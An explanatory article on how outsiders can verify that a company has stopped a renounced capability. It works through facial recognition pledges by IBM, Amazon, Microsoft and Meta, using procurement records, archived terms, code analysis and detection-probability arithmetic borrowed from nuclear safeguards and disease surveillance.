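# How outsiders can verify that a company has stopped developing a capability it renounced

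## What a renunciation covers and what would count as proof

A renunciation is a company's public statement that it has ended, or will not pursue, some capability. Several technology companies made one about facial recognition in 2020, and an AI developer might make one about a kind of model that it considers too dangerous to build. Such a statement is easy to make, and most of what it describes happens inside the company, where customers, regulators and journalists cannot see it. Verification means checking the statement despite this. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe verification tools as anything that gives one party more confidence that another is keeping to agreed rules, typically by detecting violations. Like much of this literature, their paper is about agreements between states, but the same reasoning applies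 to companies. Some of the clearest thinking about verification comes from people who search for wrecks or certify that cattle are free of a virus.

Suppose a company called Larkfield makes software that recognises shoppers' faces in video from shop cameras, and it announces that it has "stopped facial recognition". It may mean only that it no longer sells the software. It may also mean that it has switched the software off in its own shops, withdrawn the public version, ended development or research, or got rid of the data, code, trained model and team it would need to build the software again. A renunciation's scope is the set of activities it covers, and each possible scope leaves different traces.

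| Larkfield no longer... | Traces an outsider could look for | What could still be going on |
|---|---|---|
| sells it | Contracts, invoices, customers' purchasing records | Existing customers keep running it; Larkfield uses it in-house |
| uses it | Cameras and servers in operation, complaints from shoppers | Sales to other shops |
| releases it | Download pages, product features, online access | Private versions for chosen customers, and all internal work |
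| develops it | Engineers' work, computing bills, job advertisements | The finished version stays on sale |
| researches it | Papers, patents, experiments | Engineers improve the product with known methods |
| keeps the means to make it | Files, backups, staff lists | A contractor or former customer holds a copy |

A true statement about one row can mislead readers about another. If Larkfield has ended sales, a shopper still does not know whether the camera over a store's door matches faces under a contract signed last year. Ending development may be a smaller step than it sounds, because a firm with a finished product may have little development left to do. Ending release can even make checking harder. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a study of how states could check each other's compliance with AI agreements, Harack, Trager and colleagues write that anyone can observe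 the publication of a model, whereas most details of ongoing AI development are invisible by default. Once Larkfield withdraws its public version, outsiders lose the one thing they could test, and the internal work can continue.

The term "facial recognition" also needs to be defined. Veterinary epidemiologists face the same problem whenever a country claims to be free of an infection. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) lists what such a claim has to fix in advance: what counts as a case, in which population, over what period, and the lowest level of infection the search should be able to detect. Larkfield likewise has to specify whether software that unlocks a phone with its owner's face counts, whether the statement binds subsidiaries and contractors, from what date it applies,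 and whether one engineer's weekend experiment would break it. If Larkfield leaves these open, it can explain away almost anything a check finds.

A promise never to build something again is partly a statement of intent. Harack and colleagues exclude agreements that concern only beliefs or intent, because nothing observable follows from them. Outsiders can check whether Larkfield has restarted by a given date, and check again later, but they can't confirm today that it never will.

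### Stopping and being able to restart

Larkfield's product is an AI model, which consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and code that uses them to turn an input into an output. Here the input might be two photographs and the output a score for how likely they are to show the same person. Training produces the weights. A computer works through many examples, compares the model's answers with the right ones and adjusts the weights a little each time. A training run is one complete pass through this process, from start to finish. AI chips are processors specialised for the arithmetic involved, and data centres hold them in large numbers. Inference is the use of a finished model, and fine-tuning is a further, usually much smaller, round of training on an existing model.

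Making weights can be slow and expensive, but copying them is quick. When Harack and colleagues wrote, the largest models took tens of thousands of advanced chips and hundreds of millions of dollars to create. Someone with a copy of a published large model could make small changes to it for thousands of dollars on widely available consumer hardware. A face-matching model is far smaller, but it is also much easier to copy or modify than to create.

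So a company can stop completely and still be able to start again whenever it chooses. Its recovery time is how long it would need to bring the capability back into use from what it has kept. If Larkfield has the weights on a backup drive, its recovery time may be an afternoon. If it has deleted the weights but kept the data and the code, it would have to train the model again. If it has kept only the team, it would also have to collect the photographs again, though the team would already know which approaches failed. Larkfield could truthfully say "we have stopped" in all three cases.

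Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), who check that states keep nuclear material out of weapons, use a close parallel called "conversion time". The agency's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines it as the time needed to turn a given material into the metal parts of a bomb. The estimate is seven to ten days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium already in metal form, one to three months for the same materials inside used reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. These estimates make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that the state already has every facility it needs and has tested the process. Inspectors use them to decide how soon they must be able to detect a diversion.

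A similar rule would suit renunciations. If a company's recovery time is one day, a yearly audit leaves it most of the year to restart, use the capability and stop again before the auditor returns. The same audit has a fair chance of catching the work in progress if the company would need a year to rebuild. What Larkfield has kept therefore affects how often auditors need to check, even when the renunciation covers only sale or use.

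### Why a negative is hard to prove

In research on verification, the prover is the party whose claim is in question, here Larkfield, and the verifier is the party that checks it, such as a regulator, an auditor, a customer or perhaps a newspaper. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), a study of electricity meters as a check on AI data centres, the prover controls the machines and may want to run undeclared computation, while the verifier has little more than a meter it trusts. Harack and colleagues likewise plan for provers who want to demonstrate compliance while also looking for ways around the checks. This assumption may be unfair to Larkfield, but checks are of little use unless they also work on dishonest companies.

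It is easy to prove that a company has a capability and much harder to prove that it lacks one. Larkfield could prove the first by setting up a camera and recognising someone, but to prove the second it would have to rule out every place where the work might be going on. Harack and colleagues note that a prover may give a very credible account of what a particular team does, yet have great trouble showing that no other team is doing the forbidden work.

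Verifiers usually begin by asking for a declaration, which is the prover's own list of relevant sites, projects, data, models or computer use. A declaration turns a vague denial into many small claims. Larkfield might list a hundred software projects and say what each is for, and an auditor could open any of them to check. This tests whether the declaration is correct, meaning that the listed items are what Larkfield says they are. Even correctness can take separate work to establish. The power-meter study, for example, has to assume that the declared computation really ran, since a meter cannot confirm it. A declaration must also be complete, meaning that it leaves out nothing relevant. An auditor could open all hundred projects and find every description accurate even if Larkfield had left another project off the list.

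IAEA inspections at first concentrated on the nuclear material and facilities that states declared. After undeclared material and activities were found at undeclared locations in some states, the agency began a programme in 1993 to strengthen its ability to check that declarations were complete as well as correct.

One way to detect work missing from a company's list of projects is to look for traces that do not fit the list, such as an invoice for photographs that no listed project uses. Another is to track something that the hidden work would need and that exists in a known, limited quantity, usually computing power. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that a developer could account for everything its chips did and show that this adds up to their full capacity, with no large training run included. The more of the total a company explains, the less capacity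 is left for undeclared work. This method helps most when the renounced activity needs a lot of computing power, which a small face-matching model may not.

All of this requires the prover to give outsiders access, and even an innocent prover has reasons to refuse. Larkfield's project list, for example, would interest its competitors. Harack and colleagues describe the same tension between states, citing Saddam Hussein, who obstructed UN inspectors in Iraq partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned to attack his regime. A refusal should probably make a verifier somewhat more suspicious, but it is far from proof that the prover is still developing the capability.

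### What a clean search is worth

Suppose Larkfield lets an auditor in, and the auditor finds no facial recognition. How reassuring this is depends on the detection probability, which is the chance that the check would find the activity if it were still going on. The IAEA calculates it from the chance of looking in the right place while the evidence is still there and the chance of recognising that evidence. An auditor who checks half of the places where the work could be, and would recognise it 80% of the time, has a detection probability of 40%.

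Now let q be the probability, before the search, that the work continues, and let d be the detection probability. If the check never raises a false alarm, then after a clean search the probability that the work continues is

q(1 − d) / (1 − qd)

For example, if 1,000 companies are in Larkfield's position and q = 30%, then 300 are still developing facial recognition and 700 have stopped. A search with d = 90% catches 270 of the 300, so the clean results come from the 30 it missed and the 700 that have stopped. About 4% of the companies with clean results (30 of 730) are still developing it. With d = 5%, the search catches only 15, and the share rises to about 29% (285 of 985). Both auditors can report "no evidence of facial recognition", but the second auditor's report should barely lower a reader's estimate from the initial 30%.

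A search that finds nothing is evidence that the activity has stopped only to the extent that the search would have detected it. *Evaluation of temporal surveillance system sensitivity and freedom from bovine viral diarrhea*, a study of Danish dairy herds, uses an equivalent formula for the probability that a country is free of a cattle virus after surveillance has found none. People also reason in roughly this way without formulas. According to *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* by Hsu, Horng, Griffiths and Chater (2017), a rational analysis predicts that what we infer from something's absence depends on how strongly we expected it to be present.

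The IAEA commonly plans its sampling for detection probabilities of 20%, 50% or 90%, which it calls low, medium and high. If the initial probability of a violation is q = 30%, a clean result at those levels lowers it to about 26%, 18% and 4%. Most of the reassurance comes from high detection probabilities, which usually require access. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical inspection can often substitute for technical tools that do not exist yet.

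The amount of hidden work matters as much as how hard the auditor searches for it. The IAEA's sampling formula gives the number of items to examine as n = N(1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up, where N is the number of items on the list, β is the chance of a miss that the inspector will accept, and D is the number of items that conceal something. Say Larkfield has declared its 100 projects and the auditor wants a 90% chance of opening at least one that hides face-matching work. If ten projects hide such work, opening 21 is enough. If only one does, the auditor must open 90. If the work is in a project that is not on the list, opening all 100 will not reveal it. A statement such as "our audit had a 90% detection probability" therefore means little unless the auditor also states how large an operation it assumed and whether it relied on the company's own list.

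#### Where the numbers come from

The prior probability q is a judgement, and people will disagree about it. After a clean search with d = 90%, someone who started at 10% will be at about 1% and someone who started at 60% will be at about 13%, so they will still disagree, but by less. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) defends such subjective figures on the ground that a complicated search is a one-time event, with no repeated trials from which to estimate the probabilities. The same reasoning applies to Larkfield's announcement, which is also a one-time event.

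Errors in d are more dangerous, as the Air France search shows. The aircraft fell into the Atlantic in June 2009. Its two recorders each had a beacon designed to send sound signals under water, but two ships listened for 31 days and heard nothing. Stone and colleagues later put the detection probability along the ships' tracks at 77%. They had capped the figure for the sensors at 90%, because manufacturers and operators tend to be optimistic, and had allowed for beacons destroyed in the crash. By the updating rule, the silence counted heavily against the area the ships had covered. Sonar searches elsewhere in 2009 and 2010 also failed. In April 2011 a new search found the wreck inside the area the ships had covered thoroughly. When investigators connected a recovered beacon to a fully charged battery, it made no signal. It is very likely that neither beacon had worked from the start and that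 the real detection probability had been close to zero.

An auditor at Larkfield can make the same mistake by searching the company's code for the word "face" after the engineers have renamed everything "visitor analytics". The auditor can account for this risk by lowering the detection probability, d. Suppose the auditor believes that a search has a 90% detection probability if it works as planned, but that there is a one-in-three chance it is looking for the wrong sign. Then d is 60%, and a clean result lowers q from 30% to about 15%, rather than to the 4% that the unadjusted figure would give. Stone and colleagues made a similar adjustment for the first six days of air and ship searches, which they gave a 70% chance of having been ineffective for unknown reasons.

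Adding more checks helps less when they share a weakness. Stone and colleagues calculated that the ships had a 92% chance of hearing at least one beacon if the two survived or failed independently, but only 72% if whatever destroyed one would destroy the other. Three audits of Larkfield that all start from the same project list could likewise fail together if the list is incomplete.

Clean results also become weaker evidence over time. In *An evaluation of the sensitivity of acute flaccid paralysis surveillance*, a study of how well Australia would notice polio, repeated negative findings raise confidence as long as the risk of reintroduction in each period is lower than the chance of detection. But older findings lose value because the virus could have arrived since, so confidence levels off at a maximum. The same arithmetic applies to a company. If Larkfield has a 2% chance of restarting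 in any quarter, and a quarterly check would catch continuing work 20% of the time, the probability that it is clean after another good result levels off at about 92%, however many good results came before. Raising the detection probability to 50% raises that maximum to about 98%.

### False assurance and false accusation

A verifier can wrongly conclude that the work has stopped (false assurance) or that it continues (false accusation). Statisticians call such errors type I and type II, but which is which depends on the starting assumption. The IAEA's accounting tests start from the hypothesis that no material is missing, so type I is the false alarm, and inspectors generally hold its probability to about 1%. Meletis and colleagues start from the hypothesis that the infection is present, so type I is the missed infection. Choosing the starting assumption means choosing who gets the benefit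 of the doubt. A newspaper thinking of calling Larkfield's statement a lie would probably start by assuming that the work has stopped, while a regulator deciding whether to lift restrictions on the company might reasonably start by assuming that the work continues.

The updating rule above assumes that the check never flags an honest company. Meletis and colleagues explain that their field usually makes the same assumption because, where an infection is absent or rare, somebody investigates every positive test until it proves to be real or mistaken. Without that follow-up, the assumption fails, and false alarms can outnumber correct ones. Suppose 20 of 1,000 companies are still doing the renounced work, and a check catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the honest companies. It produces 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones.

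A false accusation can also come from misreading an alarm. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examines detectors that infer what an AI chip is doing from the electric current it draws. One detector from earlier research flagged 100% of the declared "prefill", the stage of ordinary inference in which a finished model processes a user's prompt. Another method compares the current with a reference set of declared work. It did well when the set included every declared workload and failed when one was missing. During undeclared work unrelated to AI, it was in alarm 99.8% of the time. This was correct, because the alarm indicates undeclared work, which may not be training. A verifier who overlooked the difference would accuse a company of training a model when it had only failed to declare a weather simulation.

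How far to guard against each error depends on how much harm it would do, and Meletis and colleagues describe a method that weighs the probability of each mistake by its expected consequences. In Larkfield's case, false assurance harms the shoppers whom the cameras still identify, while false accusation harms the company. A false accusation may also discourage other firms from renouncing anything, if they see that a company that really stopped got no credit.

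## Checking the promise against contracts and public records

An outsider can start checking a renunciation without access to the company. Public bodies in many countries must publish what they buy, so their records sometimes reveal a sale the seller never announced. The outsider writes down exactly what the company promised and when, keeps dated copies, and looks for anything that conflicts with the promise in tenders, government lists of AI systems, terms of service, job advertisements, patents and leaks. Journalists have done this, piece by piece, with the facial recognition pledges of June 2020.

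### Splitting the promise into parts

Three companies made those pledges during protests over the police killing of George Floyd. *Tech Companies Pull Back on Face Surveillance* (2020), a news item from the American privacy group EPIC, dates IBM's pledge to 8 June, Amazon's to 10 June and Microsoft's to 11 June. Vanian (2020), in *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police*, treated the pledges as much the same decision, although their wording differs in almost every part.

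| | IBM | Amazon | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | "General purpose" IBM facial recognition or analysis software | Amazon's facial recognition technology | Facial recognition technology |
| What stops | Offering it | Use by police | Sale to US police departments |
| Stated exceptions | None | Groups that look for missing children and trafficking victims | None |
| End date | None | After one year | When a national law governs the technology |

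An outsider could learn little from contracts about Microsoft's pledge, because the company's president, Brad Smith, said at the same event that it did not currently sell facial recognition to US police departments. No contract had to end. Amazon did have police customers. Meyer (2018), *Amazon and Google Are Cultivating Quiet Ties With Police and Military*, named the city of Orlando as one, and ACLU (2020), a statement by the American Civil Liberties Union, says the group exposed Amazon's secret sales to police two years before the pledge. A verifier who lists the known customers on the day of a promise can later ask each of them for purchasing records and see whether the payments stopped.

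IBM made its promise in several places, and the versions differ in scope. *IBM is exiting the face recognition business* (Axios, 2020) quotes a letter to Congress in which chief executive Arvind Krishna wrote only that IBM "no longer offers" the software. According to *IBM will no longer offer, develop, or research facial recognition technology* (Peters, 2020), IBM also told The Verge, a technology news site, that it would stop developing and researching the technology. The second version is much broader, but it rests on a remark to a reporter. A verifier should record both and note which one the chief executive signed.

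The letter also said that IBM would not condone the use of any technology, including other companies' facial recognition, for mass surveillance, racial profiling or violations of basic human rights. Three months later, IBM was more specific about which products it meant. *IBM Says U.S. Should Adopt New Export Controls on Facial Recognition Systems* (Shepardson, 2020) reported that the company asked the US government to restrict exports of the kind of system most likely to be used for those purposes, and that an IBM vice president pointed to "one to many" systems. These compare one face with a whole database to identify the person. A one-to-one system, like the one at a passport gate, only checks whether two pictures show the same person.

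### Keeping dated copies

Companies can change a web page without telling anyone, so a verifier should save the promise on the day it appears and related pages at intervals afterwards. The Wayback Machine, a public archive of dated copies of web pages, often has copies of pages the verifier didn't save at the time. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* describes what archived pages showed about Rekognition, Amazon's image analysis service.

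In its original post, Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on "police use" of its facial recognition technology. Its later terms of service are narrower. They bar "police departments" from using Rekognition's "face comparison feature" in connection with criminal investigations. Computer Weekly found the "criminal investigations" limit only in copies of the terms from 26 June 2020 onwards, while a copy from 24 June did not mention the moratorium. Amazon therefore seems to have added the moratorium to its terms about two weeks after announcing it, and to have included the limit from the start.

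This does not prove that Amazon retreated from a wider promise. Its lawyers may have just turned a two-paragraph post into contract language, and the company may have had criminal investigations in mind from the start. But someone who read only the post would have thought that police could not use the technology for anything outside the listed exceptions. Anyone accusing Amazon of breaking its word has to decide whether to judge it by the post or the contract language, and the dated copies at least show when the contract language appeared.

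Amazon has kept to the narrower text since. It extended the moratorium indefinitely on 18 May 2021, and ACLU (2021) welcomed the extension the same day. In 2022, Amazon repeated the narrower wording in the proxy statement it sent shareholders before its annual meeting. The 11 May 2026 terms of AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, still include the moratorium, with an exemption for finding missing people. Companies sometimes keep old terms online. AWS (2025), for example, is a version dated 8 August 2025. An independent archive is safer, because the company can take its own copies down.

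Microsoft's wording also changed. In 2023 the company answered reporters' questions by pointing to its website, which prohibited use of its Azure AI Face service "by or for state or local police in the US". This is broader than the 2020 pledge because it covers use as well as sale, including use by contractors on behalf of the police. It may be narrower in another respect, because it does not mention federal agencies. A verifier who checked only for sales to police departments, as the 2020 pledge would suggest, would miss other uses that the newer wording prohibits.

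Microsoft also promised to wait for a national law, and that condition seems to be unmet. Mills reports in *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced* (2026) that on 25 September 2026 members of Congress reintroduced a bill to stop federal agencies from acquiring biometric surveillance systems. If Congress passes a law governing the technology, Microsoft could start selling it to police departments without breaking its 2020 pledge, though people who remembered only the headlines about the pledge would probably think the company had lied.

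Dated copies can also show that a company has withdrawn a promise. Google's 2018 AI principles included a promise not to build AI for weapons, and its 2025 revision removed it. Before the revision, reporters had asked how the promise fitted with Project Nimbus, a contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. Israeli arms makers had to use the two companies' cloud services. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduces a Google spokesperson's reply that the contract was not for military work relevant to weapons and that Google would not design or deploy AI as weapons.

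Outsiders can easily compare Google's 2018 pledge with the revised text. A weapons contract signed after the revision would not break any current promise on weapons, but the 2018 wording still applies to earlier work. EFF, an American digital rights group, argued in 2026 that even the revised principles require Google to act over Project Nimbus. It also pointed to conflicting accounts of whether the Israeli government may use any service in Google's catalogue for any purpose. Google has declined to say publicly which account is correct.

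### Tenders and IBM's Home Office contract

A tender is a public body's invitation to bid for a contract, and the award notice that follows names the winner. One such notice raised the question of whether IBM had returned to facial recognition.

The project was older than IBM's pledge. Contracts Finder (2018), a notice on a UK government procurement site, describes a planned Biometric Matcher Platform for the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing and immigration. The ministry split the project into a technology platform and the matching algorithms that would run on it. IBM won the platform contract on 28 June 2023, for an initial five years. Find a Tender, a second official site, published the award on 21 July, and Contracts Finder (2023) followed a week later, so a search of either site in the first three weeks after the award would have missed it.

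The first notice listed the value as £65,659,748.15, excluding value added tax. The corrected figure is £54,716,456.79. The first figure is exactly 1.2 times the second, and the UK's standard rate of value added tax is 20%, so someone probably entered the price with tax included. A verifier who quotes a contract should look for a correction before publishing, because the company can easily complain about a wrong figure.

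The notices also divide the work into stages, starting with fingerprints. According to the Find a Tender correction notice, the third stage puts a face algorithm on the platform and is "an enabler for Strategic Facial Matching for Law Enforcement". The fourth moves passport and other collections onto it, and the fifth is facial matching for police purposes. These passages use the term "facial matching", so a verifier who searched the notices only for "facial recognition" could have missed them.

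Wilding asked IBM about the contract for *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*, an investigation for Liberty Investigates and The Verge. IBM spokesman Imtiaz Mufti denied that the contract conflicted with the company's 2020 commitments. He said that IBM still did not offer general purpose facial recognition and that the platform was not for mass surveillance. He said it would help police and immigration staff identify suspects against a database of fingerprints and photographs, but could not take in video, which is typically needed to pick faces out of a crowd.

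Critics answered that the platform does one-to-many matching, the type that IBM had singled out as dangerous in September 2020. Matt Mahmoudi of Amnesty International told Wilding that no use of one-to-many facial recognition is compatible with human rights law, and that IBM should honour its earlier statements and stop selling it. According to Biometric Update's *IBM facial recognition contract provokes debate on specifics, and ‘general purpose’ fear*, agencies in dozens of countries use such matching, so Amnesty's position is far from universal. But critics can cite IBM's own description of the danger without sharing that position.

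IBM can more easily defend the first sentence of its letter, because a platform for one ministry is not obviously "general purpose" and the face-matching software may not be IBM's. UKAuthority reports that the contract covers the computing infrastructure, the workflow and the integration of "matching engine software". The Home Office has commissioned tests of an algorithm from Idemia, a biometrics company, for Strategic Facial Matching, which another Find a Tender notice describes as a new national service for law enforcement. In March 2026 a member of Parliament asked when police forces would get the Idemia algorithm. The minister, Jones, replied that the Home Secretary had commissioned an inspection of how police use retrospective facial recognition, which searches stored images (*Police*, 2026).

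The stages of the contract suggest that the Idemia algorithm runs on IBM's platform. If so, IBM is installing another company's facial recognition, which would be consistent with a promise not to offer "IBM facial recognition". It would be less clearly consistent with the second part of the letter, which also covered other vendors' technology, but only when used for mass surveillance, profiling or abuses.

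The records show that IBM took on a contract to help police match faces, but whether it broke its promise depends on what "general purpose" and "mass surveillance" mean. Biometric Update found that an IBM policy paper used the first phrase without specifically defining it, and remarked that defining it now would look like changing the terms after the fact. IBM can defend the contract on the exact wording of its statements, but someone who read them in 2020 would still have been surprised by it, and the critics seem right to hold the company to the impression it chose to give. The contract also reveals almost nothing about whether IBM kept the wider promise it made to The Verge, to stop development and research.

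### Government AI inventories and the FBI

Since a 2020 executive order, US federal agencies have had to publish inventories of the AI systems they use. In January 2024 a new entry in the Justice Department's inventory disclosed an FBI project called "Amazon Rekognition – AWS – Project Tyr". According to FedScoop's *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool*, the project was in its "initiation" phase, and the FBI planned to customise the software to find images containing nudity, weapons, explosives and "other identifying information". The entry did not mention facial recognition.

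Amazon replied that it had not relaxed the moratorium, that Rekognition has many features unrelated to faces, and that nothing in the disclosure indicated a violation. Amazon was right on the last point, since software can look for guns in photographs without recognising anyone. But the disclosure did not rule out face matching, and neither Amazon nor the department would tell FedScoop whether the FBI had access to that feature.

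As Computer Weekly explains, a Rekognition customer calls one function to label the objects in a picture and another to analyse faces, and each needs its own permission. Computer Weekly asked Amazon whether it had restricted the FBI's access to the face functions. Amazon did not address this in its reply, and the FBI declined to comment. A simple list of the functions open to the FBI's account would probably have answered the main question without revealing any photographs. Public records are seldom that detailed, so a verifier who finds an entry like this one should use it to ask for the list.

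Even if the FBI was matching faces, it might not have broken Amazon's rule. The moratorium covers "police departments", which the Rekognition clauses of the 2026 AWS terms do not define. The clause just before the moratorium sets conditions for "Law Enforcement Agencies" that use face comparison in criminal investigations. It defines these agencies as government bodies whose main purpose is criminal investigation, apprehension and prosecution, which seems to include the FBI. The clause also cites an FBI statement as an example of how to disclose the use of facial recognition.

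Forbidding something in one clause and regulating it in the next looks odd, but there may be an innocent explanation. Amazon told shareholders that it had revised its legal terms for law enforcement in early 2020, before the moratorium, so the conditions may be left over from then. The conditions may also be meant for agencies that Amazon does not count as police departments. Computer Weekly asked whether the moratorium covers federal agencies and got no direct answer.

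Critics read the promise more broadly. Matt Cagle, an ACLU lawyer, told FedScoop that Amazon had committed to keeping face recognition from law enforcement, so supplying it to the Justice Department would raise serious questions about deception. Caitlin Seeley George of the campaign group Fight for the Future objected that companies can decide for themselves what their promises mean. Her objection holds whether or not the FBI used face matching, because Amazon both wrote the moratorium and interprets it.

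The AWS conditions also require a law enforcement agency that uses Rekognition in criminal investigations to publish a description of how it uses facial recognition, which outsiders can search for. If an agency is known to be a customer and has published nothing, either it does not use the service for investigations or it is breaking the terms. But the agency has wide discretion over what to publish and where, so a verifier could easily overlook a disclosure.

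Inventories are also incomplete. Project Tyr was missing from an earlier version of the Justice Department's list and from a consolidated federal list of September 2023. The web page was dated October 2013, seven years before the order that created the inventories. FedScoop cited a 2019 report that the FBI had begun testing Rekognition's face matching on surveillance footage in 2018, but the department would not say whether this was Project Tyr. It makes sense to archive the inventories as regularly as the company's promises, because a newly listed project may have started earlier.

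### Job advertisements, patents and leaks

Contracts and inventories record sales, while job advertisements and patents can provide some evidence of development and research. If Larkfield advertised for an engineer with face-matching experience six months after its renunciation, that would be a good reason to ask questions. But it would be weak evidence of continued development, because the same skills are useful for software that blurs faces, and companies often copy old advertisements. The lack of such an advertisement wouldn't show that development had stopped either, since Larkfield may have kept the engineers it had.

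Outsiders can compare a patent application's filing date with the date of the promise. The publication date can mislead because patent offices usually publish an application about 18 months after the first filing, so one that appears a year after a renunciation normally describes work from before it. An application filed after the renunciation is better evidence of continued research, although companies also patent ideas they never build. A company that wants to hide its research can keep it as a trade secret and file nothing.

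Leaks and court cases sometimes expose what none of these records contain. OECD's *Amazon Accused of Violating Sanctions by Selling Facial Recognition Tech to Russia* (2024) is an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents. It describes how Charles Forrest, a former Amazon employee, alleged at a UK tribunal that the company had sold Rekognition to VisionLabs, a Russian firm, through a Dutch shell company. Amazon denies it, and the allegation may be false. But if such a sale took place, no tender would have shown it, and searching for VisionLabs even in Amazon's own customer list would have found nothing.

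A product can also reach a customer that has no contract with its maker. Documents described by Fortune (2025) show the Israeli military buying OpenAI's models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. OpenAI said it had no partnership with that military, which can be true even if the military bought its models from Microsoft. A verifier should therefore search for resellers as well as for the company that made the promise. A verifier should not expect companies to disclose these sales in their own publications, since Microsoft's 40-page report on responsible AI for 2024 did not mention its military contracts.

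The most recent leak concerns Amazon's Rekognition. On 16 November 2026 The Guardian reported, from leaked documents and military sources, that the Israeli military had uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to an Amazon data centre near Tel Aviv in early 2024. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims* summarises the investigation. The military reportedly used Rekognition to identify hostages and people it suspected of terrorism. An AWS spokesperson told The Guardian that the company had no "visibility" into customers' work in its cloud. The Israeli military told The Jerusalem Post that it would not discuss its operational contracts.

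This use is weak evidence that Amazon broke its pledge, because the pledge may well not cover it. An army is not a police department, and identifying suspected militants in a war is probably not a "criminal investigation" under the terms. Amazon's looser June 2020 announcement also covered only police use. The exemption for missing people may cover the search for hostages. It may also cover an earlier Israeli project from October 2023, described by Biometric Update, that used Rekognition to locate the missing and the dead.

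The remark about visibility matters more for verification. In 2022 Amazon told shareholders that AWS would suspend or cut off Rekognition customers if it determined that they were breaking the rules. But if AWS cannot see what customers do, it has to learn of violations some other way, such as from the customer, a journalist or a leak. In the Israeli case the customer may have told it. Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition* relays The Guardian's finding that the military unit had informed Amazon of its plan to use Rekognition for facial recognition. A US police department that ignored the moratorium, however, would have good reason not to tell Amazon, so Amazon could sincerely state that no police department was using the feature in investigations and be wrong.

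### Estimating the chance of detection

How reassuring it is to search and find nothing depends on who the customers would be. Suppose there is a 30% chance that Larkfield is still selling its software. If its only plausible buyers are large public bodies, perhaps 90% of sales would lead to a published notice, and a careful searcher might recognise 80% of those notices. The search would then have a 72% chance of detecting a sale if there was one, and finding nothing would lower the 30% to about 11%.

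Larkfield's real customers are mostly shops, which publish no tenders. If only one buyer in ten is a public body, the chance of detecting a single sale falls to about 7%, and an equally careful search lowers the 30% only to about 28%. These inputs are guesses, but a searcher can improve them by counting how many sales known from other sources would also have turned up in the public records.

Internal research is even harder to find because it needs no customer. If Larkfield's engineers keep improving the model on the company's own computers and file no patents, a search of public records has almost no chance of detecting the work, so finding nothing should barely change the 30% estimate.

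## Testing products and models for the renounced capability

Examining a company's software can reveal work that public records miss. A verifier needs only a copy of a released app to read its code, and only an ordinary customer account to try the old use again. Testing whether an AI model still has an ability that the company says is gone is harder, and usually requires the company's help unless the weights are public.

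### Reading released code

Apps often contain features that users cannot see, because a developer may ship a feature's code months early and keep it switched off until launch. Anyone who downloads the app can check for such code through static analysis, which means unpacking the app's files and reading them without running the program. They might look for a face-matching model, a database field for faceprints, or the text of an alert that no user has received. This doesn't require the company's cooperation, although its terms of service may forbid such analysis.

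In June 2026, WIRED reported finding NameTag, an unreleased face recognition feature, in an app made by Meta, which owns Facebook. Meta had publicly given up one form of facial recognition five years earlier. In *An Update On Our Use of Face Recognition*, Pesenti (2021) announced that Facebook would stop automatically recognising people in photos and videos, and that Meta would delete more than a billion people's face templates. A template, or faceprint, is a list of numbers that describes a face so that software can compare it with others. More than a third of Facebook's daily users had opted in to face recognition.

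In the announcement, Meta renounced one use of facial recognition and the data behind that use, but left itself free to keep developing the technology. Pesenti, then the company's vice president of artificial intelligence, wrote that Meta would keep working on facial recognition for narrow uses such as unlocking an account. It would also keep exploring recognition that runs on a person's own device and sends no face data to an outside server. Meta promised to delete the templates but did not mention the model that produced them. It also promised to disclose the intended use of any future application.

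By February 2026 the New York Times had obtained an internal memo about putting NameTag into Meta's camera-equipped smart glasses. MacRumors (2026) quotes Meta's reply that it was "still thinking through options". Kaspersky's *Meta vs. privacy* quotes another statement, made before WIRED's report, in which Meta said that competitors offered this type of product and "we do not". Both statements are about what Meta had released, and Meta did not deny in either one that it was developing the feature.

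WIRED found the code in the Meta AI app, which owners of the glasses install on their phones. Constantin (2026), in *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*, reports that the software was on 50 million phones. According to Kaspersky's account of the investigation, Meta had added the code gradually since January. EFF confirmed that the code was there through its own static analysis. Once active, the feature would use one-to-many matching, turning each new face in the wearer's view into 2,048 numbers and comparing them with every faceprint in the user's database.

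Reading code does not always show that it works. EFF describes a more direct test by another researcher, who connected a phone to a computer in debugging mode and used a few commands to add a face to the app's database. The glasses then detected that face when it came into view.

This is strong evidence that Meta had built a working face matcher and delivered it to customers' phones. It does not show that customers could use the feature, that Meta had decided to launch it, or that anyone at Meta had used it to identify strangers. An EFF technologist who examined the code told WIRED that the feature was not available to consumers but seemed "nearly ready to go".

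Harrison Dupré reports Meta's reply at length in *Meta Furious Over Bombshell Smart Glasses Revelation*. The company said the code was evidence of an exploration it had already acknowledged, that nothing had "shipped to consumers", that it had made no final decision and that it was not building a central database of faces. Its spokesman Andy Stone called the reporting dishonest because WIRED did not mention until the fourth paragraph that the feature was off. Stone had a point, since a feature that nobody can switch on is far from launched. But Meta's claim that nothing had shipped is true only of the usable feature, because the code itself was on people's phones. Exploring a feature by writing the code, building the model and testing both is also development, so if Meta had renounced development, its defence would have been an admission that it had broken that commitment.

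Meta removed the code the day after WIRED's report, according to Constantin, but denied that the two were connected. EFF found that the 5 June update removed the recognition code, the "Person recognized" alerts, and the models and databases, leaving almost no trace of the system.

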